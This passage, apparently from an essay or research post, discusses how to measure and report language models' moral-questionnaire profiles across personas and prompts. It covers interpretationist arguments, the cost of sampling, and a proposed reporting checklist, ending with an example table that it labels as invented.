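Even if the default character is special, it might not have values in the full sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) examines whether language models have beliefs and desires, and treats robust dispositions to act as a key condition. By that standard, a high care score is evidence that a model values care only if the model also acts caringly in many settings. Jung and colleagues found little relation between models' MFQ scores and the advice they gave. The default profile may still pass this test, but nobody yet has good grounds for calling it the model's own values.

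### Measuring the whole map

A third view is that researchers should measure how a model's profile changes with the prompt rather than look for the right profile. On this view, the default profile is one data point, and every persona, language or system prompt adds another. Costa and Vicente already use the questionnaire in a similar way, as a probe of how a model represents personas "rather than as an assessment of model morality".

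Interpretationism, a view in philosophy, supports this approach. It holds that someone has beliefs and desires if assuming so explains their behaviour well, including what they would do in other circumstances. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) uses this view to argue that some behaviour of language models is evidence that they have beliefs, desires and intentions. For a language model, other circumstances include other prompts, so the default profile covers very little of the relevant behaviour.

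But mapping a model's answers across personas doesn't make them all equally informative about its values. An actor who plays a murderer isn't revealing a wish to kill, because the script explains the lines. An interpretationist could likewise attribute a model's persona answers to a single disposition to follow role instructions, and look for its values in the answers those instructions don't explain. The best candidates would be answers that persist even when the model plays people who would usually reject them. The clearest example from Lee and colleagues was condemning cruelty to animals, but most people would do that anyway.

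Nobody can measure a model's scores under every possible prompt, and even a modest sample takes many requests. Adding a second position for the persona in the prompt, a reversed answer scale and two more languages to the 100-persona test would multiply the number of requests by 12, to 360,000 per model. Reading digit probabilities, where a company exposes them, would cut that to 36,000.

A smaller set of personas would be enough for many purposes. With 100 personas, the standard error of S is about 0.03 to 0.04 for most models. With 25, it would be roughly twice as large. That would still be precise enough to show that personas matter more than repeat noise, but not to rank most of the 15 models, whose values are close together.

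A map also doesn't show what a model is like as shipped, because it doesn't indicate how often each prompt occurs. If $f(c)$ is the profile in context $c$ and $w_c$ is the share of conversations with that context, the average profile that users meet is

$$\bar{m} = \sum_c w_c\, f(c)$$

Companies can estimate $w_c$ from their logs, but outside researchers can't. As a rough substitute, they could precede the questionnaire with real opening messages from public collections of chatbot conversations, much as Abdulhai and colleagues did with book dialogues.

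Even the right average can hide large differences between conversations. If the gap is 1.9 in 90% of conversations and −0.4 in the other 10%, the average is 1.67, which is close to the default.

### What a study should report

Readers can judge what a default profile is worth if a study reports five things, most of which cost little.

The first is the default under several neutral prompts. Lu and colleagues used four system prompts that told the model to behave normally, such as "Respond as yourself", plus an empty one. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five versions of each task prompt, written by five language models that were asked to make the original clearer. Rewording moderately changed the values that models reported, but their value-guided decisions were highly stable. The study averages its results over the five versions, but a report should also give the range, because a persona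 must shift scores by more than that. On the MFQ-30, five neutral prompts with ten repeats each take 1,500 requests, or 5% of the number in the 100-persona test.

A study should also report the spread of scores over a stated set of personas, with the full description of each. If some personas are dropped from a model's results because of missing answers, the study should name them or compare all models on the personas they share.

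Third, a study should report repeat noise next to that spread, in rating points, and state the temperature. Fourth, it should give the number of usable answers per question for each condition, including the one with no persona. Shu and colleagues measured something similar, the share of replies whose first token was a valid option, before they looked at the answers themselves. A count per question would have settled the doubt about Claude Sonnet 4.5's row of twos.

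Finally, any label such as "liberal" needs a named human sample for comparison, along with the sample's date, country, questionnaire version and average scores. Below is an example report for one model, with invented results.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Default gap over five neutral prompts | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.2) |
| S over 100 published personas | 0.75 |
| Repeat deviation at a temperature of 0.1 | 0.10 |
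| Questions with at least nine usable replies out of ten | 26 of 30 (the other four are on purity) |
| Human comparison | Average moderate American, 2008 form: gap of 0.89 |

This table would show that a persona that lowers the gap by 0.3 has no more effect than a change of neutral wording, while one that lowers it by 2 has a real effect. It would also show that the purity score is unreliable, because four of its six questions have missing answers.
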